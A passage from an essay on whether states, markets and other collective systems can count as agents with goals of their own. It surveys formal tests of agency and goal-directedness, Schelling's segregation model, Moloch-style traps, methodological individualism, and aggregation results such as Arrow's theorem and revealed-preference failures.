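With natural logarithms, each partner's expected score rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because multiplication strengthens what they agree on. If they instead drew lots to decide whose distribution to follow, each would expect −0.417, which is worse than acting alone. Lee and colleagues proved that drawing lots can never make some members better off without making others worse off. They also proved that two agents with different distributions cannot both gain when there are only two outcomes. The bakery's probability for bread would then lie between the partners' own, so whichever of them favoured bread more strongly would lose.

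This meets Kulveit's first requirement, since the bakery is the same kind of object as each partner. It works less well as a test of agency. We can multiply the distributions of any people, including strangers in a shopping centre, and two strangers might both count as gaining without ever doing anything together. It also fails to detect the cult, whose members have already adopted the cult's aims. Lee and colleagues designed the theory for the parts of a neural network, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, so its fit to social groups remains to be shown.

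### Agents and devices

Other researchers have tried to turn Dennett's idea directly into a test. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A *device* description states which output follows which input. An *agent* description states a goal, and predicts that the system will usually do what best serves it. Let *D* be the probability that the device descriptions give to the observed outputs, averaged over all the candidates, and *G* the corresponding average for the agent descriptions. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

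probability that the system is an agent = *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*).

In the most general version, each extra bit in a description's length halves its weight in the averages. Suppose a system has one good description as an agent and one as a device, and both predict it perfectly. If the device description is ten bits longer, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, that the system is an agent. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short. The go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is very short.

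Orseau and colleagues accept that the test is relative to an observer's knowledge and abilities, as Dennett's stances are. An observer with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device that contains a planner, which would add at most the length of the planner to the description. They therefore consider a version of the test that also penalizes computing time.

The test also allows for mistakes. Suppose a central bank makes 20 decisions to raise, hold or cut its interest rate, and each time exactly one option is best for keeping inflation at 2%. The bank chooses the best option 17 times. If we assume the bank is aiming for 2% inflation but don't know how often it errs, the test's formula gives this record a probability of 1 in 191,520. If the bank chose at random, the probability would be about 1 in 3.5 billion.

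But we can compare the agent description with a better alternative than chance. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a one-line formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the level of output, and it closely matched the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992. The formula describes the central bank as a device. Judged only by its record in ordinary times, a central bank may be about as hard to classify as a thermostat.

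### Changing what actions do

Zachary Kenton and his co-authors proposed a test in "Discovering Agents" (2022) that does not rely on a past record. An agent, they say, is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The system's policy, π, is the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does. Let *w* be the way the world responds to its actions. The system passes if there are two possible responses, *w*₁ and *w*₂, for which

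π(*w*₁) ≠ π(*w*₂).

The policy itself has to change. If it merely gives a different output because it received a different input, that doesn't count.

Kenton and his co-authors also distinguish ends from means. A central bank changes interest rates to influence spending and, through it, inflation. Suppose spending no longer affected inflation. If the bank's policy still depended on how interest rates affect spending, spending would be one of its ends; otherwise, it would be only a means.

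We can test whether a thermostat is an agent by connecting its switch to a cooler instead of a boiler. An agent that wanted the room at 20 degrees would start switching the cooler on when the room was too warm. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is too cold. (Opening a window makes the boiler run for longer, but it doesn't change the thermostat's policy.) An engineer who had known about the cooler would have wired the switch the other way round, so the thermostat and its engineer together pass the test. We therefore have to decide whether the engineer is part of the system before we apply the test.

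High interest rates during high inflation don't show that a central bank is an agent, since Taylor's formula would produce them too. We need to see the bank respond differently to the *same* inflation after it learns that the effects of its actions have changed. For instance, if most homeowners switch to fixed-rate mortgages, a rise in interest rates takes longer to reduce their spending, so an agent would probably act earlier. Something close to this happened in the United States and Britain, where interest rates were near zero by early 2009 and further cuts could do little. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England began buying bonds on a large scale to bring down long-term rates, a measure that Taylor's formula doesn't include.

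The test depends on what a system believes about the effects of its decisions, as well as on the actual effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) restates it as whether a system would adapt if it "were aware" that its decisions had different effects. In late 2021 Turkey's central bank cut its main interest rate from 19% to 14% while inflation was around 20% and rising. The cuts look perverse unless whoever chose them believed, as President Erdoğan said he did, that high interest rates cause inflation. Erdoğan had dismissed governors who resisted him, so the agent identified by the test in this case may be him rather than the bank.

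Suppose we count share prices as a stock market's actions, and suppose its aim is to send money to the most productive firms. We could test this by comparing two firms with the same expected dividends and risks, only one of which can raise money by issuing shares. If the market used prices to direct investment, it should price the two firms differently, because only one firm's share price affects how much money it can raise. But traders who care about returns will price them alike. Prices do sometimes respond to their own effects. If depositors treat a bank's falling share price as a warning, bad news can make traders sell much faster than they otherwise would, because they expect the fall itself to start a run. The way the market sets prices then depends on the effects those prices have. But the faster selling helps cause a collapse that hardly any trader wanted, and it is hard to name an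 outcome for the whole market that it serves.

Spelling rules do worse on this test. If their aim were to show readers how words sound, we would expect "knight" to have lost its *k*, which English speakers stopped pronouncing about three centuries ago, but everyone still writes it. Spelling habits can change when their effects do. When phone companies charged for each short text message, people began to write "gr8" and "u". But each writer saved money or effort by doing so, which explains the change without giving the spelling an aim of its own. Better evidence of such an aim would be spellings that shifted in a way that kept English easy to read, even though no individual writer had a reason to change them. When governments reform spelling on purpose, as the German-speaking countries agreed to do in 1996, the governments count as the agents.

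### Degrees of goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and his co-authors replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" (2024). Given a goal, they ask how much better it predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. In the simplest case the system chooses once among *n* options, and the goal gives each option *d* a value *U*(*d*). The model supposes that the system chooses *d* with a probability proportional to *e* to the power β*U*(*d*). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it chooses the best option. The measure is

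max over β of the average of [log₂ *p*(*d*) + log₂ *n*],

where *p*(*d*) is the probability that the model gives to the option the system actually chose. The central bank that chose best 17 times out of 20 scores about 0.83 bits per decision. A perfect record would score log₂ 3, or about 1.58, and random choice would score 0.

This number can be misleading if we invent the goal after seeing the choices. A boulder that always rolls downhill gets the highest score for the goal of being as low as possible. The measure compares the goal's predictions with guessing. Orseau and colleagues instead compare them with those of the best mechanical account, and physics predicts the boulder's movement better than the goal does.

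### A goal for everything

In "True Believers", Dennett raised the difficulty that this view seems to make even a lectern an agent. One could say that the lectern in his lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with these attitudes would stay where it is, as the lectern does. Dennett answered that describing the lectern this way gives us no predictions that we didn't already have.

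Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) make the same reply formally in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count something as an agent if, in every situation it could face, its policy is a best response for some goal. Everything meets this definition, because any policy is a best response for a goal that ranks all outcomes equally. They point out that attributing such a goal to something leads to no false predictions, but to no useful ones either. To exclude things like lecterns, they require a *non-trivial* agent to have different policies in at least two situations.

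For a group they also require that a model with one agent should agree with the detailed model of its members. Suppose we make some change, *y*, to the members. Write *L*(*y*) for the result that the detailed model gives, τ for the translation of that result into facts about the group, and ω for the translation of the change itself. Then the group model *H* must satisfy

τ(*L*(*y*)) = *H*(ω(*y*)).

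Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses whatever the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward, but they proved that a model with a single reward-seeking agent correctly describes the pair. A whole can therefore have an aim that none of its parts has, even when there is no trap or disagreement between the parts.

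They then simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country may pollute. Each citizen benefits from some domestic pollution but suffers from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels under three voting rules by treating each country as one agent. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report how much they value each outcome and pay for the loss their report causes others, so they have no reason to lie. The second rule adopts the median vote, and the third adopts the vote of one citizen drawn at random. The table compares the average prediction error, summed over the five countries, with the error from predicting no change.

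| Voting rule | Countries as agents | No change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random citizen | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The last row shows that a country can fail to be an agent even when a perfectly purposeful person makes every decision in it. The results in the other two rows are less impressive than they look. The first rule picks the pollution level with the highest total value to the citizens, so the country is almost bound to behave like one large citizen. The prediction that nothing will change is also easy to beat. To predict what a country would do, the researchers had to train a neural network on the changes in its citizens' preferences, so even though they treated the country as an agent here, they still had to study its members.

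The reply that treating a system as an agent improves prediction works only if people make their predictions before they know the result. In 1875, someone who believed that states want legibility would have wrongly expected Mississippi to build on its new system of property assessment. Asking what the returning landowners wanted would have led to the right prediction. Unless the believer can say in advance which states will be captured, attributing a desire for legibility to the state is no more useful here than attributing to a lectern a desire to stay where it is.

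## The view that there are only people and their incentives

Individualists think every collective system is like Mississippi, where the landowners' wishes explain what the state did. They say that only people have aims, and that once we know what each person wants and stands to gain or lose, we can explain a state or a market without attributing aims to it. They can also point out that people easily bring about outcomes none of them wants.

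### Schelling's board

The best-known demonstration is in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* by the economist Thomas Schelling (1971). He scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 208 squares. A counter's neighbours were those on the eight squares around it, or fewer at the edges. A counter stayed where it was if at least half its neighbours had its own colour, so an even mixture was enough. Otherwise, he moved it to the nearest empty square that met this condition.

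At the start, 43 counters were discontent. Each move changed two neighbourhoods, so some counters that had been content had to move too. Once all were content, counters of one colour shared it with about five-sixths of their neighbours on average, and counters of the other colour with about four-fifths. About 40% of the counters had no neighbour of the other colour, up from 10% at the start. Schelling also tried other demands.

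| What each counter requires | Neighbours of its own colour at the end |
| --- | --- |
| About a third of its neighbours like itself | Under 60% |
| Half its neighbours like itself | 80–83%, or about 90% with a different order of moves |
| Three like itself on the eight surrounding squares | Just over 75% |

In the last row, each counter needs three neighbours of its own colour, and the number of the other colour doesn't matter, so it could have as many as five. But many squares were empty, so a counter typically had only five or six neighbours, and three of its own colour were usually at least half of them.

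Schelling found only slight segregation when his counters required about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves. People often say that even a 30% requirement produces sharp segregation. Condensed Concepts' *The emergence of social segregation* (2019) gives the usual figure of 70% similar neighbours, which comes from a version of the model in the programming system NetLogo. That version is stricter for a counter with eight neighbours, which needs three like itself because 30% of eight is 2.4. In Schelling's version, two were enough.

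*The Math of Segregation*, by Brian Hayes (American Scientist, 2013), describes stranger results. George Barmpalias, Richard Elwes and Andy Lewis-Pye studied very large populations arranged in a ring, where discontented members of opposite colours swap places. They proved that single-colour blocks end up longer when members require between about 35% and 50% of their neighbours to share their colour than when they require exactly 50%. At 50%, many small solid blocks form early and stop one another from growing, while the looser requirement produces fewer blocks with more room to grow. When Hayes ran the NetLogo version with requirements well above 75%, the counters never settled down and the board stayed mixed, even though every counter was following a rule to move away from the other colour.

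Anyone who inferred a town's wishes from its map would therefore get both cases wrong. Schelling argued against supposing that an "unseen hand" separates people according to some popular will. A depression lowers nearly everyone's income, he pointed out, but nobody concludes that the public wanted to be poorer.

Schelling's model doesn't explain how American cities came to be divided. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who admires the model, says in *The Schelling Model* (2012) that it has nothing to do with the origins of segregation as Americans actually practised it. Schelling himself left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and was willing to rank his own subject third in importance. From the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration avoided insuring mortgages in Black districts and recommended covenants that barred residents by race. This was an organisation's policy,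 so the history fits List and Pettit's account better than Schelling's. His model shows only that we can't infer such a policy from a map of a segregated city.

### An arms race and Moloch

The village shopkeepers were already in a trap when their example began. An arms race shows how such a trap can arise. Two rival countries, A and B, live in peace until somebody invents a missile. Building one lowers a country's score by 3 points. If only one country has a missile, it gains 5 points and its rival loses 5. If both build one, those gains and losses cancel, and each country ends up 3 points worse off. The table gives A's score and then B's.

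| | B builds | B holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A builds | −3, −3 | 2, −5 |
| A holds back | −5, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each country does 2 points better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and both end up 3 points worse off than before the invention. If the missile cost 6 points, neither would build it. In general, the race begins when a weapon costs less than the advantage it gives, and a treaty can stop the race by adding a penalty larger than the difference, which is 2 points here.

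*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) collects fourteen such traps, from arms races to scientists who can't adopt stricter statistics without publishing less than their rivals. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, an ancient god to whom parents sacrificed their children, stands for something monstrous in modern civilisation. In Alexander's general account, people are competing for one thing when a chance comes up to get ahead by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest copy them or drop out. In the end everyone has roughly the same relative position as before, but has lost what they gave up.

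One of Alexander's examples is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks or criticises either rule. Every citizen hates the rules but obeys them because they expect the others to enforce them. If a dictator were responsible, the citizens could bribe or overthrow him, but only the citizens themselves keep the rules in force. Alexander finds the image of Moloch powerful because imagining the system as an agent brings out how far "the system isn't an agent".

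The shocks and the missiles also need different remedies. If everyone in Alexander's country stopped the shocks at once, nobody would have a reason to start again, so the citizens need only a signal that they all trust. The two missile powers need inspectors and penalties, because each would want to rebuild immediately even if both disarmed together. We learn this by asking what each person or government would do next. Saying "Moloch wants it" describes both cases equally well and doesn't help us find a remedy for either.

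When a system gets round an obstacle, we need to know whether its members would have done so anyway for their own reasons. In 1922 the Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could keep. It did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building cruisers of almost exactly the largest size it allowed. A defender of Moloch might say that the arms race found a way round the treaty, as a creature would. It does look like that, and finding a way round obstacles is how we told the chess program from the earthquake. But each government still wanted an advantage over its rivals, and the treaty had closed only one way of getting it.

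Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and argues that the outlook would change if they were only 95% selfish. If that means giving other people's interests a twentieth of the weight of one's own, both countries would still build missiles. Building gains a country 2 points and takes 5 from its rival, so each country would have to give its rival's losses at least 40% of the weight of its own. A twentieth would be enough only where the gain was no more than a twentieth of the harm to others.

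### Methodological individualism

The general doctrine behind these explanations is *methodological individualism*. The sociologist Max Weber introduced it, although the economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the term, according to Libertarianism.org's entry *Individualism, Methodological*. As Heath (2024) describes it in *Methodological Individualism*, the doctrine requires us to explain social phenomena by showing how they result from what individuals do, and to explain what individuals do by the beliefs and desires that moved them. It is a rule for explanation and has no particular politics. Heath quotes Weber's warning that an individualistic method does not imply individualistic values, and Jon Elster defended the doctrine in a debate among Marxists.

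Elster called methodological individualism "trivially true" in 1989. The philosopher Daniel Little quotes the remark in *Methodological individualism today* (2012), a post on Understanding Society, but is more doubtful. He finds only one part clearly plausible, the claim that social things consist of people and what they do. List and Pettit accept that claim too, so their disagreement with Moen can't be about that. The disputed part is the rule about explanation, which, as Little points out, excludes any satisfactory explanation of one social fact by another that doesn't pass through individuals.

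The rule works best when we can take people's desires as given, as we can with drivers who want to get home. It is less helpful with Kulveit's cult. Explaining the cult's behaviour by its members' desire to serve it is correct, but we will probably also want to know where that desire came from. An individualist can go back another step, to a recruiter and a lonely student. But the recruiter's desires may come from the cult as well, and by then we are tracing how the doctrine spreads from person to person. So people's desires are sometimes produced by the system we hoped to use them to explain, though this doesn't make the doctrine an agent.

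### Buchanan and Hayek

The economist James Buchanan made a more fundamental objection in his 1954 article "Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets". Kenneth Arrow had asked whether any voting rule could turn people's rankings into a rational ranking for society. Buchanan replied that we can't call society rational or irrational unless we suppose that it exists as an organism apart from its members. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) quotes his remark that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility".

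Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the point in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. A voter who wants more police will normally want still more if police wages fall. They complained that economists too readily say the same of the town. What the town does depends on its voting rule as well as its voters. If only a third of voters would want more police however low wages fell, a town that decides by majority wouldn't hire more. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason to expect such a rule to produce an orderly series of results, or to want it to.

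List and Pettit agree that the result depends on the rule and that voting alone can produce contradictions. But they draw a different conclusion, because some groups notice the contradictions and correct them. Buchanan's objection is therefore strong against a "will of the people" inferred from a single referendum, but weaker against a court that has to reconcile its new rulings with its earlier ones.

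This view also counts against the idea that a market has a single will, and Friedrich Hayek made a separate argument against it. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he said that calling a market "an economy" is misleading. Strictly speaking, an economy is something like a household or a firm, which has one set of ends and allocates its means among them by importance. A market connects many such economies, whose ends have no common order of importance. Hayek proposed calling it a *catallaxy*, from a Greek verb meaning "to exchange".

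A steel mill, for instance, may sell to both a hospital and a casino. The hospital's managers and the casino's owners disagree about which use of the steel matters more, but no one has to decide who is right. If the price of steel rises and the casino cancels its order, that is because its owners decided that the building was no longer worth the money, not because the market concluded that gambling is frivolous.

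Hayek also argued that the distribution of income in a market can't be just or unjust, because only conduct can be, and nobody has distributed the income. We can accept what he says about ends and still reject that conclusion. Legislators choose the laws of property and inheritance under which a market operates. If those laws have terrible results and legislators could change them, we can blame the legislators without supposing that the market intended those results.

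### Officials who want larger budgets

Buchanan took the same view of government. In Econlib's *Marginal Notes on Reading Political Philosophy*, an appendix to the 1962 book, he describes the state as a set of rules or institutions through which people act collectively. The individualist then has to explain why a state might persistently do what most of its citizens don't want. The obvious answer is that the state employs people who want those things done.

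In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen observed that most things a senior official might want, such as salary, staff, reputation and power, tend to come with a larger budget. He assumed that officials therefore seek the largest budget they can get, as long as it covers the cost of what they promise. The legislature that pays them has no other supplier and knows much less than they do about costs, so they can make it a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

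Suppose a legislature is deciding how many land registries to fund. Each costs 8 million a year, and the legislature values each additional one less than the one before.

| Registries | Total worth (millions) | Total cost (millions) | Net gain (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 24 | 3 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 35 | 40 | −5 |

A well-informed legislature would fund two land registries. The officials offer it four or none, and it has no reason to refuse four, since together they are worth exactly what they cost. (In practice, the officials might have to offer a deal worth slightly more than it costs.) The legislature ends up with twice as many registries as it would have chosen because the officials want larger budgets. They would have been as happy to spend the money on lighthouses, but someone looking at the result might well say that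 the state wants to register land.

The model probably gives officials too much power, since a legislature can order an audit or ask for a price list. It probably also gives them too simple a motive. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials often prefer a small office with interesting work to a large one full of routine, and British officials had by then moved much routine work into separate agencies. Niskanen later revised his assumption to say that officials seek the part of the budget left over after they have met the minimum cost of the work, which they can spend at their discretion. The Saudi tax offices are a harder case for either version, because their staff presumably wanted to keep their budgets, but the king had oil and could do without the offices.

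### "State preferences"

Eric Nordlinger thought that political scientists underestimated how often democratic governments act against the wishes of powerful groups. In *On the Autonomy of the Democratic State* (1981) he called a state autonomous to the extent that it turns its own preferences into public policy. This resembles the 2022 commenter's claim, but Nordlinger held that only individuals have preferences, so he defined the state as the people whose offices let them make decisions binding on everyone. "State preferences" are these officials' preferences, with more weight given to the more powerful.

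He distinguished three situations. In the first, officials do what they want even though the most powerful private groups oppose it. In the second, they begin at odds with those groups and persuade them to change their minds. In the third, there is no conflict, but he argued that we shouldn't assume the officials are taking orders, because they may be doing what they already wanted to do. All three count as autonomy, and none requires the state to have a mind apart from its officials.

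This is a useful way to read Scott, who left it unclear whether the aims belonged to the state or its officials. But it has trouble with the vote about the safety device. Suppose the three employees are ministers deciding whether to buy a radar system, and each doubts a different premise. All three want to keep the money, so on Nordlinger's definition the state prefers to keep it, however we weight their preferences. But if they vote honestly on each premise, the state buys the radar. Nordlinger could reply, as Moen does, that real ministers would vote tactically, but the definition still gives the wrong answer whenever they don't.

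### The state as an appearance

Philip Abrams, a British sociologist, doubted that officials make up any such thing as the state. In "Notes on the Difficulty of Studying the State", a 1977 paper first published in 1988, he separated the *state-system*, the ministries, courts, police forces and armies, from the *state-idea*, the belief that a single power with a common purpose stands behind them. In his view the institutions and the belief exist, but the single power does not. He called the state "the mask which prevents our seeing political practice as it is". He thought the belief helps governments because people put up with things done by "the state" that they would resent if they saw particular officials and interests at work.

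Timothy Mitchell asked how the state comes to appear separate from society. In "The Limits of the State" (1991), he described how the king of Saudi Arabia demanded more money from Aramco, the American-owned company that produced his oil. Aramco paid, but with the US government's approval it deducted the extra payments from its American taxes. American taxpayers therefore funded a subsidy to the king that Congress had never voted on. This makes it hard to say whether Aramco was then a private firm or part of American foreign policy. Mitchell concluded that governments and firms draw the line between state and society as they deal with each other, often to their own advantage.

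He thought that everyday routines make the state look like a separate thing. When soldiers have drilled until they move together, an army seems to be a machine that they have joined, although it consists only of the soldiers, their movements and their equipment. Passports and border posts have a similar effect on how a country appears.

Neither Mitchell nor Abrams fully supports the individualist view. Mitchell criticised Nordlinger for reducing the state to the preferences of its officials, because organised routines also shape what officials want and can do. Abrams may encourage people who believe in egregores, since he describes an idea in millions of heads that makes people pay taxes and go to war. Kulveit would call that a memeplex. But Abrams thought the mask was useful to particular people who hold power, and he saw no need to ask what purposes of its own it might have.

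### When other people take over the posts

The main reply to individualism is that some explanations remain true whoever is involved, and lose something if we restate them person by person. In 1955 the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum asked how we could explain to someone from a society without banks why a cashier hands over money for a signed slip of paper. We would have to mention the job, the account and the bank. Describing the cashier's character wouldn't help, because any other cashier would have done the same.

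Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit later gave a physical example. Someone boils water in a closed flask, and it cracks. Certain molecules struck the weak place in the glass, and in principle we could list them. But if those molecules had been elsewhere, others would have cracked the flask, because the water was boiling. The list is accurate and leaves that out. A list of the planters who voted to cut Mississippi's taxes would likewise leave out that other planters in the same seats would probably have cut them too. (How far this is true of people in office is a matter for evidence, and a president surely makes more difference than a cashier.)

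Individualists answer that roles and rules are part of a person's situation. The cashier wants to keep her job, knows what the bank requires and expects the manager to check. Her replacement will be in the same situation, so she will do the same. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins accepted what he called "half-way" explanations, such as tracing inflation to full employment, as long as someone could eventually complete them by describing people's beliefs, resources and relations to one another. In *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism*, Nathalie Bulle and Francesco Di Iorio say that individualists such as Weber never meant to ban social and institutional factors from explanations. They think critics got that idea by reading later ideas about language into older work.

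The answer is convincing, but it makes the doctrine much less demanding. An individualist who may mention the bank's rules, the manager's authority and what everyone expects of everyone else is using nearly everything that List and Pettit use, since they also say that a group is only its members and the way they are organised. He can give the same kind of account of the party that voted for lower taxes in January and had to find cuts in September, because its earlier votes are now part of each member's situation. When the members discuss which of those votes to drop, Pettit will say that the party is making up its mind, while the individualist will attribute this only to the members.

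## Whether a market can rank outcomes consistently

A group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when none of its members has circular preferences. When members of a party notice that its votes conflict, they can meet and drop one of those votes. Nobody in a market has the job of resolving such conflicts, so a market's choices will be consistent only if buying and selling happen to make them so.

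### Votes that go in a circle

The French mathematician Condorcet described the simplest case in 1785. Suppose three villagers must choose one thing to build.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Bridge | School | Well |
| Ben | School | Well | Bridge |
| Cat | Well | Bridge | School |

The bridge beats the school by two votes to one, the school beats the well, and the well beats the bridge. If the village votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can get any result. An outsider could also make money from the village. If it has plans for a well, he can offer to swap them for plans for a school in return for a small fee, and a majority will agree. He can then charge a second fee to swap the school plans for bridge plans, and a third to swap those for the well plans. The village ends up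 with the plans it started with, having paid three fees.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer voting rule can't solve the problem. We want a rule that turns the members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking that compares every pair of options and never goes in a circle. In its usual form, the theorem places four conditions on the rule:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
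- *Unanimity.* If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each member ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No member's preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.

No rule for a finite group of two or more people meets all four. (List and Pettit's theorem is the counterpart for judgments.)

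The third condition is the easiest to break. Suppose the villagers give two points to their first choice and one to their second. All three options tie on three points. If Ben then decides that the well is worse than the bridge, the bridge gets four points and the school still has three. The group now ranks the bridge above the school, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

As with judgments, a group can rank outcomes consistently if its members' opinions fit a pattern. If the villagers were only choosing how much to spend, and each liked an amount less the further it was from their own favourite, majority votes would not go in a circle.

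Arrow's theorem is about collective choice in general, and Arrow counted voting and the market as the two ways a capitalist democracy makes social choices. But his rules use only people's rankings, whereas market outcomes depend on how much people will pay, so a rich person's wishes count for more. To find out whether a market's choices are consistent, we need to look at what people buy.

### Alf and Bill go shopping

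Economists often test a buyer's consistency with the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, a consistent buyer who chooses basket A when they could have afforded basket B will not choose B when they could have afforded A.

Suppose Alf and Bill each have 12 coins a week to spend on fruit. Alf wants six pears first and spends the rest on apples. Bill wants six apples first and spends the rest on pears. In the first week an apple costs 1 coin and a pear costs 2. In the second week the prices are swapped.

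| | Week 1 (pears dear) | Week 2 (apples dear) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alf | 0 apples, 6 pears | 3 apples, 6 pears |
| Bill | 6 apples, 3 pears | 6 apples, 0 pears |
| Total | 6 apples, 9 pears | 9 apples, 6 pears |

Alf and Bill are each consistent. Alf could not afford his second basket in week 1, and Bill could not afford his first basket in week 2, because each would have cost 15 coins. But together they spent 24 coins each week, when the combined basket they bought in the other week would have cost only 21. If we treated them as a single shopper, we would have to say that this shopper preferred each combined basket to the other.

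The price change alters who has money left over. When pears are expensive, Bill has coins left over and spends them on pears. When apples are expensive, Alf has coins left over and spends them on apples. So together they buy more of whichever fruit costs more, although neither is doing anything odd.

*Consumer*, a set of slides for a microeconomics textbook, draws a similar case and explains that its Alf and Bill are "too dissimilar" in their preferences. It would be reassuring if inconsistency came only from unusual pairs of people. In the early 1970s, however, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that consistent consumers can produce almost any pattern of total demand. They considered people who bring goods to a market and exchange them. A person's *excess demand* for a good is the amount they want to end up with minus the amount they brought. As the economist Alan Kirman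 (1992) explains in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, total excess demand inherits only three properties from that of individuals:

1. A small change in prices doesn't make it jump.
2. Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.
3. At any prices, the goods that people want to acquire are worth the same in total as the goods they want to give up.

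Debreu showed that for any function with these properties, some group of perfectly consistent consumers has a total excess demand that matches it, as long as no price gets too close to zero. The total can therefore violate the weak axiom. Supply may also equal demand at several sets of prices, some of which may be unstable. *The Perils of Antitrust Econometrics* (Lozada, 2023) points out that total demand for a good may not even fall when its price rises.

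Kirman and a colleague proved in 1986 that the result still holds when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. But these theorems only establish what is possible, and a real market may rank outcomes much more consistently than the worst case they allow.

### When a market acts as one buyer

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman found the condition under which total demand depends only on prices and total income, however people divide that income among themselves. At any given prices, each person's demand for a good must take the form

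demand = *a* + *b* × income,

where *a* may differ from person to person but *b* must be the same for everyone. If we add up all the demands, we get the sum of the *a*'s plus *b* times total income, so it doesn't matter who has the money.

The condition requires everyone to spend an extra coin in the same way, which Alf and Bill don't do. If we take a coin from Alf in week 2 and give it to Bill, Alf buys half an apple less and Bill buys a whole pear, so total demand changes even though total income stays the same. Lozada thinks the condition is unrealistic because it requires the rich to spend any additional money exactly as the poor do. A poor family may spend much of an extra £100 on food, while a rich family probably won't spend any of it that way.

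A market can also consistently rank outcomes if each person divides their spending in proportions that don't depend on their income and each person's share of total income never changes, but that is hardly more plausible. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv ask when a single agent can have preferences of the same kind as the population it represents. They find that, among other things, each additional unit of what people receive must be worth as much to them as the one before, so a tenth apple would have to please Alf as much as the first.

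Many economic models nevertheless treat all the consumers in a country as one "representative individual". Kirman thought this device "deserves a decent burial". He argued that even if an imaginary person's choices match the combined choices of all consumers, a new policy may affect people differently and change the total in a way that this person's preferences don't predict. For instance, a rule that restricts borrowing to buy shares matters only to investors who borrow.

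He also described an example by Michael Jerison that makes it especially hard to say what a market prefers. Two people with fixed shares of total income face two sets of prices and incomes. A representative individual who makes exactly the same purchases as the two of them together prefers the first situation, but both people prefer the second. The representative's preferences summarize total purchases, which don't show who got what. The two people's own preferences already explain those purchases. The purchases are also the only evidence a believer in egregores could cite here for a market will opposed to that of everyone in it.

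Modeling an economy as one person can also create puzzles that disappear when the model includes many people. Total spending in the United States varies less than economists would expect from one person who received the whole country's income and planned ahead. Some economists tried to explain this by giving the imagined person very elaborate beliefs about the distant future. Richard Clarida got similarly smooth spending from a model of many ordinary planners who differed only in age.

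Differences between people can make total demand more orderly. Werner Hildenbrand showed that if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below it, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even though this needn't be true of each consumer. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that if preferences are spread out enough, total demand is well behaved even when people aren't maximising anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. So a market may pass a test of consistency that its members would fail. Its consistency would then come from averaging, and would give us no more reason to say the market has a preference than a steady birth rate gives us to say a country has one.

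### Traders with vetoes

In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth says he began with the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that hardly anybody can reliably beat a financial market. Some theorems seem to show that a system nobody can exploit must maximise a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that the system always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Wentworth therefore wondered what the utility function of the world's financial markets was. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that they don't have one, because their preferences are incomplete.

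Suppose a market consists of two traders and there are three possible outcomes, with these utilities:

| Outcome | First trader | Second trader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 3 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 3 |
| x+ | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The market moves from one outcome to another only if both traders gain. If it is at x, it will move to x+ but not to y. If it is at y, it will not move at all, because the second trader would lose from a move to x or x+. The traders jointly prefer x+ to x, but they have no joint preference between x and y, or between x+ and y.

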